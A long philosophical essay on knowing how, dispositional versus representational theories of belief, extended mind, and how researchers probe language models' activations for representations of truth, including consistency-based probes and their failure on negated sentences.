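They needed the second condition because of another of Ryle's objections, that telling a stupid player any set of truths would not be enough to make him clever. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still can't swim.

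A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. If John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire, he may believe that that man's trousers are on fire without realising that he is the man. When he realises this, he will behave very differently, although on one common view he believes the same proposition as before. Stanley and Williamson held that the beginner and the swimmer likewise know the same fact, but that only the swimmer thinks of the way of swimming practically.

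Their main argument for the analysis came from grammar. Nora knows where her bicycle is if she knows a proposition that answers "Where is it?", for example, that it is in the shed. She knows who can mend it if she knows, for example, that her brother can. "Nora knows how to ride it" appears to have the same structure, so it should be true if she knows a proposition that answers "How could I ride it?" One answer is enough, since a cook who knows only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta.

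Other languages complicate this argument. The French say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb never introduces a question or a "that" clause. A Russian speaker can use it alongside the ordinary verb for "know" to say, without contradiction, that John knows how to play the piano but doesn't know how to play it. An intellectualist can reply that the first half means that John knows how one plays the piano, and the second that he doesn't know how to play it himself.

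Noë asks why the grammar should settle anything about the mind, even if the intellectualists are right about it. He thinks grammar can mislead, and that Ryle was distinguishing two kinds of knowledge, not two kinds of sentence. The argument from grammar is some evidence that people who know how to do things know propositions, but it is little evidence about what knowing those propositions consists in, which is what dispositionalists and representationalists disagree about.

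Noë also objects that Stanley and Williamson have no independent reason to believe in practical modes of presentation. We have reason to think that John's two beliefs are about the same man before we explain how they differ, but unless we already accept the analysis, we have none to think that a cyclist and someone who merely watches her know the same fact about cycling. Noë concludes that Stanley and Williamson have kept Ryle's distinction under another name. Others suspect that thinking "practically" of a way to do something just means knowing how to do it.

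Stanley later tried to do without practical modes. He suggested that the beginner knows only how he could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick answered with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. Glick did not think practical modes solved the problem either, and argued against them in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015).

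Carlotta Pavese has given the most definite account of what a practical mode might be. She compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps a particular system can carry out. Suppose one device can add and another can only count upwards by one. The instruction "start at zero and add 4 three times" is enough for the first device to multiply 3 by 4. The second device can't follow it until someone breaks each addition into four steps of counting, or twelve steps in all. Pavese thinks that swimmers similarly represent swimming through instructions they can already carry out, and that beginners do not.

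This makes practical modes much less mysterious and explains why someone who has one can perform the task. But a critic can say that the explanation relies on the most basic abilities, which do not consist in knowing any fact. The device that adds, for example, need not know anything about how it adds. Pavese can accept this and still hold that a complex skill like swimming involves knowing a fact, because the swimmer represents how the parts of the skill fit together.

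### A pianist, a ski instructor and a patient

Stanley and Williamson argued that knowing how is not an ability, because people can have one without the other. A great pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play but no longer can. A ski instructor may know how to perform a jump and teach it successfully without being able to do it herself.

Noë does not think that the pianist who lost her arms has lost her ability to play. A pianist without a piano cannot play either, but nobody would say that she has lost her ability, because she only lacks something she needs to use it. Noë thinks we regard the missing arms in the same way at first. This becomes less plausible as the years pass, especially since the brain areas that controlled her hands may reorganise after an amputation. Dispositionalists say something similar about a paralysed person's beliefs.

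The instructor's case depends on her history. If she used to do the jump and is now too old for it, she is like the pianist. If she has never been able to do it, Noë would say that she knows a fact about how one does the jump, but doesn't know how to do it. An intellectualist can accept this description, since the analysis requires Hannah to know a way for *her* to ride. Neither case seems to decide the issue.

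Ability is not enough for knowing how. In Katherine Hawley's 2003 example, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps on the packet without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't bear the tapping. Susie annoys him whenever she tries, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what annoys him. This favours the intellectualist, who can say that there is no way of acting that Susie knows to be a way to annoy Joe.

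Evidence from amnesia seems to favour Ryle. Surgeons treated the severe epilepsy of a patient known as HM by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. Afterwards, he could not form new memories of facts or events. In a study that Brenda Milner reported in 1962, he traced the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror, which is difficult at first because the mirror reverses some of the movements. HM improved over ten trials, although he could not retain new facts about how to do the task from one trial to the next.

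Many philosophers and psychologists have concluded that the brain stores skills and facts in separate systems, and that knowing how is therefore not a kind of knowing that. In 2013 Pavese, and Stanley with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, replied that HM could not do the task at the start of a trial until someone told him what it was. His performance therefore depended partly on knowing a fact, which is a good reason to deny that his skill was entirely separate from his knowledge of facts. But if the instructions were much the same each time, they cannot explain why he got better, so something else in him must have changed. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept that skill involves more than factual knowledge.

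Pavese says the change in HM was in a representation of movement, which is practical even if it does not involve concepts. A representationalist about belief can agree that HM had stored a representation but deny that it was a belief. If someone had asked him whether he was likely to do better than a beginner, he could not have used the skill he had learned to work out the answer.

### Ball players and a dog

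When ball players are about to catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead to where it is going, but they believe they are watching the ball the whole time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have argued that the players therefore know how to catch but lack the belief that intellectualism requires, because they do not believe that looking ahead is part of catching.

An intellectualist who is also a dispositionalist can reply that the players do believe it. On Stalnaker's account of belief, a player believes it if she wants to catch the ball and regularly does so by looking ahead. If she sincerely denies that she looks ahead, then on this account she also has a false belief about what she does. Stalnaker holds that knowing how is a kind of knowing that because he thinks knowing a fact is itself largely a matter of being disposed to act in certain ways, so he and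 Ryle have little left to disagree about.

Noë suggests, against Stanley and Williamson, that all knowing that depends on knowing how. To know that a tomato is red, a person must have the concept of red, and having that concept probably consists in being disposed to apply it to the right things. If having a concept always consisted in knowing further facts, she would need further concepts to know those facts, and so on. Stephen Hetherington goes further and holds that knowing that something is so just is the ability to represent it accurately in various ways, such as saying it or answering questions about it. Someone who regards factual knowledge as a capacity still has to explain what the capacity enables a person to do. Longworth (2025) takes up this question and traces an apparent disagreement about it between Ryle and an earlier Oxford philosopher, John Cook Wilson.

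Noë's dog Pip knows how to catch a Frisbee. If intellectualism is true, Pip must know some fact about catching Frisbees. Stanley and Williamson answered that people ascribe knowledge of facts to dogs just as readily, for example when they say Pip knows he has to go into the kitchen when visitors come. Noë replied that he was asking what Pip knows, not what people say about Pip. He thinks Pip can clearly catch a Frisbee, but that it is an open question whether Pip can grasp a proposition. The experiments with rats and pellets make it more plausible that some animals act on information about the world, but they do not show that a dog needs information about how it catches in order to catch.

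### What a language model can do

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, apply a related distinction to language models. They say that a model has "instrumental knowledge" if it can respond successfully to a wide enough range of requests, with answers that are often relevant and roughly true. They suggest that it acquires this knowledge by learning to recognise tasks in text. For instance, "TL;DR" usually comes before a summary, so a model that recognises it can better predict the words that follow. "Worldly knowledge" also requires a world model, which represents things in a way that preserves their structure, such as how objects move when pushed.

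To illustrate the difference, they asked GPT-4 which is easier, balancing a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the wrong answer in eight of ten trials. They suggest that GPT-4 may have judged how plausible each phrase was by how often its words occur together, a method that works better for common phrases than for rare ones. Two questions put to one model in 2023 are weak evidence about later models. Still, someone who had imagined the objects would hardly change her answer because "ball" was replaced with "sphere".

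Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. This is not quite the same as Ryle's knowing how, and is close to Hetherington's view of all factual knowledge. GPT-4 would then know that balancing a ball on a box is easier because it could say so when asked. But it could say so in one wording and usually not in the other, and the definition does not make clear which should count. Yildirim and Paul think that models may have worldly knowledge to some degree. They expect training to produce only as much detail as common tasks require, because detailed world models take a lot of computation. They cite experiments on a small network trained on the board game Othello as evidence that predicting text can produce a world model, but admit that the step to ordinary language is uncertain.

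In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more exact account of when a success shows an ability. They imagine Kevin, who correctly identifies every vase he is given as genuine Ming or a forgery. He may have memorised the right answers for these vases, or he may be picking out the ones in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. In either case, his success is not evidence that he can detect forgeries in general.

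Something similar happens with real models. Researchers found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences had enough words in common. It did worse on examples designed to make the shortcuts fail. Another group found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

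Harding and Sharadin's solution is to adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. On their analysis, a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that task. They call this "trying", but do not claim that models have intentions. They also propose a test for it, which has two parts:

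- The output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
- It should stay the same when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter.

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when she replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when she writes "plus" for the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to every question would still answer 57 when she asked for 24 + 34. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57 at first, but its answer would probably change when she wrote "plus". GPT-4's answers about the ball and the box changed when the ball was called a sphere, which makes no difference to how hard it is to balance. By this test, GPT-4 was not comparing the difficulty of two ways of balancing things, even when its answer was correct.

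Because the analysis mentions conditions, a model can have an ability that it does not always show. It may fail at a task when a user asks in one way and succeed when she first gives it examples. If a company adds a perfect filter that blocks every harmful answer, the model and filter together cannot produce one, but Harding and Sharadin hold that the model keeps its general ability to do so. Noë's pianist is in much the same position.

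A capability in this sense does not require knowing how. Susie reliably annoys Joe when she tries to, so by a similar standard she is able to annoy him, although she has no idea how she does it. On this analysis, a model can also be capable of addition without believing anything about it. The analysis is therefore useful to people deciding whether a model is safe to release, because they can find out what it is able to do without first settling whether it has beliefs.

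It also means the test cannot distinguish two systems that behave alike in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, Block's look-up machine could hold a conversation. Harding and Sharadin accept that a behavioural test may not distinguish understanding a language from being sensitive to which words occur together, and that researchers may have to look inside a model to find out which it is doing.

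## People who half believe (1998–2025)

A ball player may look ahead of the ball while sincerely saying that she is watching it. People's words and reactions also conflict on more serious matters. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes the Skywalk, a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon. A typical visitor knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says that it will bear her weight, but she may still tremble as she steps onto it.

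The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave the best-known case of this kind in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and passionately. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never look bright to her. A good comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white student, although her black students make just as many good comments. This bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

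Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He calls this in-between belief. He compares her case to a computer that rarely crashes except just after printing. He might call the computer stable if his son wanted to play games on it, but unstable if a friend wanted to print her dissertation. Similarly, someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say she believes the races are equally intelligent, while a black student warning another about her class can say she doesn't. A careful answer has to describe how she reacts in different situations.

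Someone who was 60 per cent confident that the races are equally intelligent would hedge in a debate, but Juliet does not. A single degree of confidence, like the one Ramsey worked out for his traveller, would therefore not describe her accurately.

Schwitzgebel's verdict follows from his version of liberal dispositionalism, which he illustrates in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this is disposed to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Such dispositions to act, feel and think make up the belief's profile, which a person can match more or less closely, just as she can be more or less extraverted. Juliet matches part of the profile for believing in equality and part of the one for believing the opposite.

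### Alief and conflicting beliefs

Tamar Gendler, who introduced the term "alief" in 2008, would say that Juliet simply believes the races are equally intelligent. An alief is a habitual or automatic pattern of response, and Juliet's aliefs conflict with her belief. Gendler separates the two mainly because beliefs change in response to evidence, while aliefs change only as habits do. Juliet formed her opinion by reading research, but that research hasn't changed how she reacts in class.

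The distinction seems to suit Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but he drives towards it anyway on each of the next two mornings. Aaron Zimmerman, who holds a view like Gendler's, pointed out that it would be wrong to call such a person ignorant or to try to persuade him with arguments, because he needs a reminder rather than evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that we can still criticise Ben for stupidly thinking the bridge was open, which is how we treat people with false beliefs.

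He also doubts that responsiveness to evidence separates belief from alief. When he starts using a new car park, he soon turns the right way out of his office without thinking about it, so habits can respond to evidence. But Juliet's considered opinion is tied to her politics, and she might be very slow to give it up if the research changed. He cites a 2009 report by Ashby Plant and colleagues that implicit prejudice fell sharply among people exposed to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. That evidence is weak, since Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek found almost no change in a much larger sample the following year. Gendler could also accept that belief and alief differ in degree and still find the distinction useful. But some of Juliet's biased reactions are themselves judgments, such as that a particular student is not very bright, and it is hard to see why these should have nothing to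 do with what she believes.

Another possibility is that Juliet has two contradictory beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Against dispositionalism* (2017) that she stores them in separate fragments of memory. She uses the egalitarian one when she speaks and plans, and the racist one produces her quicker reactions. They compare her to David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could keep all three beliefs because he never considered them all at once.

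Schwitzgebel objects that saying Juliet believes both things is only confusing. To make sense of it, one has to add that she acts like an egalitarian in some respects and not in others, which is already the in-between answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that they are also describing how her mind is organised. This is a fair reply if the two stored beliefs can be detected other than through the reactions they are supposed to explain, but otherwise "racist fragment" is just another name for those reactions.

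Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that different in-between cases need different explanations. Someone who can no longer recall an old friend's name but can pick it out of a list has a stored belief that is hard to reach. A man who feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but can't defend the idea in debates and is swayed by arguments against it, has conflicting beliefs. In Juliet's case, they suggest, a conscious belief conflicts with information that only unconscious processes can use. A dispositionalist who says only that each person partly matches a profile misses these differences. Schwitzgebel can describe them, since the three people differ in what they would do and feel, but he doesn't explain them.

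### Three problems for stored beliefs

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists assume too much about how the mind works. He mainly objects to the view that each belief is a separate stored item and that there is always a fact about which items caused an action.

He calls his first difficulty the problem of causal specification. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, and so on. If these beliefs can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. Inspector Clouseau had only two beliefs that might have led to his conclusion, so it was reasonable to ask which he used, but it seems absurd to ask which of a billion beliefs got Cynthia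 off the couch.

A representationalist could say that Cynthia has one detailed map of the fridge. She could hardly attend to the whole map at once, so Schwitzgebel asks which part of it she used. This may be easier to answer than the original question, because a map has far fewer parts than there are sentences that describe it. But if the map replaces the sentences, most of her billion beliefs are no longer stored items.

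The problem of tacit belief is where to draw the line between what a person has stored and what she could quickly work out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experimenters could find this line by measuring response times, because inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. If a man agrees that there are eight planets faster than he agrees that there are fewer than 127, he has probably stored only the first. The experimenters would have to rule out other causes of the delay, such as the unfamiliar number. Schwitzgebel's deeper objection, as Ludwig's lecture outline *Dispositionalism, Yay!* summarises it, is that the distinction plays no part in how we ordinarily ascribe beliefs. We would say the man believes there are fewer than 127 planets even if he took half a second longer to agree.

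The problem of indiscrete belief is that people can gain or lose beliefs gradually. At college, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later he could no longer recall it but would have recognised it, and eventually he forgot it entirely. If the belief was a stored item, it must either still be there or have vanished at some moment, though he noticed no change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that an item can become gradually harder to reach before it disappears. That explains the fading well, but if a trace of the name remained that almost nothing could bring back, it would be odd to insist that he still believes his roommate's friend had that name. Moore and Botterill allow that it may be vague whether a person believes something even when it is clear what he has stored.

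### What Rudolfo has inside

With that concession, the two sides can agree about most human cases. Schwitzgebel uses Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, to show where they still disagree. In *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024), he adds that Rudolfo eats oak trees whole and naps at the bottom of lakes, but is otherwise easy to understand. He files his clients' tax forms by April 15 and gets anxious when one may be late. If he learns someone filed on April 1, he concludes that she met the deadline. Schwitzgebel also stipulates that Rudolfo has the conscious experiences one would expect.

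Schwitzgebel then asks whether we would have to scan or dissect Rudolfo to find out whether he believes that taxes are due on April 15. A representationalist who says no concedes that the right dispositions are enough for belief. If the answer is yes, Rudolfo's clients don't know whether he believes it, even though they know everything about how he acts and feels. If a scan showed that he lacked the required internal structure, Schwitzgebel thinks we would need a new word, perhaps "belief*", for what Rudolfo shares with us. We could use that word for everything we now use "belief" for, so what it describes is probably what we meant by "belief" all along.

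Moore and Botterill's discussion of natural kinds suggests an answer. People recognise tigers by their stripes, but an albino tiger is still a tiger because of its underlying nature. An alien could behave like a believer without being one if "belief" is a word like "tiger", but not if it is a word like "extravert". Rudolfo's clients use it more like "extravert", since they want to know whether he will file on time. A psychologist studying how human memory works may have good reason to use it like "tiger".

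The example also depends on how much Schwitzgebel has stipulated. Block's look-up machine could produce Rudolfo's conversation, but it would not feel anxious or draw any conclusions, so Schwitzgebel can deny that it has beliefs without asking how its parts are arranged. But a client cannot simply see anxiety or inference, so his account helps less than it first appears to in deciding whether a real stranger has beliefs.

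Schwitzgebel accepts that human beliefs may be sentences in a language of thought. He thinks such sentences would count as beliefs because they produce the right pattern of dispositions, which something else might produce in another species.

### The case from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise. They argue that we should identify beliefs with whatever best explains what beliefs do, and that structured representations explain it best. A disposition causes nothing by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a person disposed to fetch a beer gets up only when something happens in her mind. They think this event is the activation of a representation.

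In one of their examples, people asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. The obvious explanation is that people represent the instructions differently, and that the word "not" makes a representation harder to use. In another experiment, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. Flashing the 3 helped them respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not help them respond to a 3. It looks as though their minds carried out the inference automatically, much as the mechanism in Nora's belief box did.

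They also argue that beliefs obey laws we would not expect from common sense. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on boring tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it was fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students who received $20 later gave the tasks an average rating of −0.05 for enjoyment, and those who received $1 gave them 1.35. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Someone who thinks of himself as honest but has lied for $1 lacks the excuse that $20 would give him, and he can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe that the tasks were fun.

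This is probably not a law. In a 2024 study by David Vaidis and colleagues, 39 laboratories asked students to write essays against their own opinions. Dissonance theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more than students who have little choice, but the researchers did not find this difference.

The experiments on sorting and inference are better evidence that human thinking uses structured representations. Schwitzgebel can accept that. If Rudolfo sorted cards equally fast whichever instruction he received, we would conclude that his mind works differently from ours, not that he had no beliefs about which cards to pick out.

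### Believing what one reads

If beliefs are stored representations, a person might store a claim before deciding whether it is true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini call this the Spinozan theory, on which people automatically believe every claim they understand, and rejecting one takes further effort. On the rival Cartesian theory, people first understand a claim and then accept it, reject it or suspend judgment. Mandelbaum defends the Spinozan theory. He holds that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it even after rejecting it as obviously false, because she has stored it and it has begun to influence her thinking.

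Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone tested the theory in 1993. They had students read reports of two crimes as the text moved across a screen, and told the students that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. In one report, the false statements made the crime seem worse, and in the other they made it seem less serious. Half the students also had to watch a row of moving digits and press a button whenever they saw a 5. All the students then recommended prison sentences.

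Students with nothing else to do recommended an average sentence of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they made it seem less serious, a difference of one year. Students who were watching the digits recommended averages of 11.15 and 5.83 years, a difference of more than five years. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that both groups had believed the false statements at first, and that the distracted students had failed to reject them.

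A simpler explanation is that the distracted students remembered the statements but not their colours. Most of what people read is meant to be true, so they might have assumed that these statements were too. Later experiments also count against the Spinozan theory. In 2005, Uri Hasson and colleagues found that interrupting people made them forget that a statement was false only if knowing it was false told them little. Someone who learns that it is false that a shop is open knows that the shop is closed, but someone who learns that it is false that a man walks barefoot to work knows hardly anything more about him. In 2022, Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment of Gilbert's and found no bias towards accepting implausible statements. The evidence is therefore weakest for claims like the one about paper dogs.

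Even if people store every claim they read, a dispositionalist need not say that they believe the claims they reject. Someone who laughs at the idea of paper dogs has very few of the dispositions that make up a belief in them, even if she has stored the claim that they exist.

### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill's main objection to Schwitzgebel develops the one Chisholm and Geach made to Ryle. Most people who believed that a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates believed it and drank. Schwitzgebel treats such cases as exceptions to a typical pattern, but Moore and Botterill argue that most beliefs have no typical pattern. Someone who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena may never act on it except by saying so,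 and then only if she wants to be informative. They conclude that beliefs are information, which people use in different ways. They say that defining a belief by its effects is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey would take by various means of transport.

Schwitzgebel has a good reply about Napoleon, because the dispositions he associates with a belief include inferences and feelings. The believer is disposed to conclude that Napoleon died on an island, and to be surprised by a guidebook that says he died in Paris. For the belief about the time, a dispositionalist can replace the endless list of reactions with a formula like Stalnaker's, which says that the believer is disposed to act in ways that would achieve her goals if it were 6.30. A liberal dispositionalist can accept the reference to goals.

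Schwitzgebel finds it harder to say which exceptions count. A skater who doesn't warn others about thin ice because he would enjoy watching them fall in still fully believes that the ice is thin, whereas Juliet's reactions make her an in-between believer. Schwitzgebel therefore needs a principle that excuses the skater's silence but not Juliet's surprise. He suggests, roughly, that we should not excuse a reaction if doing so would make the ascription less useful, and he admits that the limits are difficult to state. When a reader of his blog raised the case of Bill, who knows when his taxes are due and doesn't care, Schwitzgebel replied that he was sympathetic to the complaint that such qualifications are too vague.

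### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that if a belief is whatever plays the right part in a person's life, it might not have to be inside her head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes useful information. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

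They did not think that everything a person can look up is one of her beliefs. They listed four features of Otto's case:

- He uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

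They were unsure about the last condition, since a person might acquire an ordinary belief without ever consciously accepting it. But without that condition, Otto would believe anything a prankster wrote in his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers rejected the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. They replied that we don't say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Otto relies on his notebook as unthinkingly as she relies on her memory, so they thought a belief about the notebook added nothing to the explanation of what he does.

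Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the main objection in 2001. They argued that Otto's use of the notebook does not make it part of his mind, any more than his use of a pencil does. The marks in the notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas Adams and Aizawa thought the states of Inga's brain have meaning without such agreement. Human memory also has regularities that notebooks lack. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, but Otto can read the middle of a list as easily as either end. This gives anyone who agrees with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that beliefs are the states psychological laws describe a good reason to say that the notebook contains no beliefs. Clark and Chalmers can answer that Rudolfo's memory might not follow those laws either.

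Otto also differs from Inga in ways that matter to a dispositionalist. If a friend remarks that the museum is on 42nd Street, Inga will be surprised and correct him at once, but Otto won't be surprised until he opens his notebook. On an account like Schwitzgebel's, Otto may be another person who only half believes.

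## Looking for beliefs inside language models (2022–2026)

A language model's activations can't be read the way Otto's notebook can. For each token, they are lists of often thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking whether such a list marks a sentence as true. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small separate classifier, to make that judgment from the numbers alone. If a model internally marks some sentences as true and others as false, and its output depends on those marks, representationalists have found something much like a belief box.

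### How a probe works

A researcher writes many sentences that she knows to be true or false and runs each one through the model. In most current models, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones but never back, so only the end of a sentence can carry a verdict on the whole of it. She therefore saves the activations for the last word, in one of the layers. Call this list of numbers h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

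p = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h had only two numbers, θ were (1, −0.5) and b were −0.5. If "Comets are icy" produced the activations (2, 1), the total would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be 0.73. If "Comets are warm" produced (−1, 1), the total would be −2, and p would be 0.12. Training adjusts θ and b, but not the language model, until p is near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. The trained θ defines a direction, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the sentence being true.

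In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained and tested somewhat more complicated probes on 6,084 sentences about six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth to see whether it had learned a general sign of truth, and the probes did fairly well.

### Asking only for consistency

This method works only with sentences the researcher can label as true or false, and if she shares a common misconception, the probe will learn it too. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without these labels. They took a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and ran it through the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Whatever the right answer is, exactly one of the two versions is true.

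Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version, and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the "No" version. Burns and colleagues trained the probe to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty that shrinks as the smaller probability approaches 0. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. One that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0. Because the formula rewards extreme answers, such a probe could at best show what a model believes, not the strength of the belief, which Ramsey wanted to measure in his traveller.

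Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a linear probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the models to answer wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The method seemed to have found what UnifiedQA knew rather than what it wrote.

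But the formula contains no term for truth. Suppose the training data are four sentences and their negations, and Tom is right about everything except the shape of the earth. The table shows p⁺ and p⁻ for three probes. One responds to whether a sentence is true, one to whether it lacks the word "not", and one to whether Tom would accept it.

| Sentence, then its negation | True | Lacks "not" | Tom would accept it |
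|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ice is frozen water | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Rome is in Spain | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| The earth is flat | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs judged correctly | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

All three probes meet the consistency requirement perfectly. Burns and colleagues anticipated the problem with "not". Before training, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same with the "No" versions, so that the two groups would no longer look different. This doesn't solve the problem with Tom. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general problem. Once the most prominent difference within the pairs is removed, the method will pick out the next most prominent, which may not be truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge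 discovery* (2023) had made a similar argument against relying on consistency.

### What the probes had learned

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained hardly any negations, so they made some by turning sentences like "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new sentences were true. The table gives the probes' accuracy on scientific facts, based on activations from three of the model's later layers.

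| Test sentences | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, when the probe had trained on no negations | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

In the middle row, the probes did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right about only 18 per cent of the negated facts, because every answer it got right on the original facts would now be wrong. These probes got about twice as many right, so the negation affected their verdicts but did not reliably reverse them. Even after training on every fact in its original form and on hundreds of other negated sentences, they did little better than chance.

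The consistency method did no better. Its accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 was the lowest possible score, because the loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true" and the researchers pick whichever fits better. In two of the three layers, the probes had evidently learned to detect negation. In one of these layers, the average score was 0.990 for sentences without "not" and 0.012 for sentences with it.

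The subtraction should have prevented a linear probe from doing this, because it gives the weighted total the same average in both groups. Levinstein and Herrmann gave these figures for a more flexible probe with a middle layer of 100 units, but they tried several designs and none was accurate. The method had also been weak in the original study on GPT-J, the only model there with the same general architecture as LLaMA, where its accuracy was about 62 per cent.

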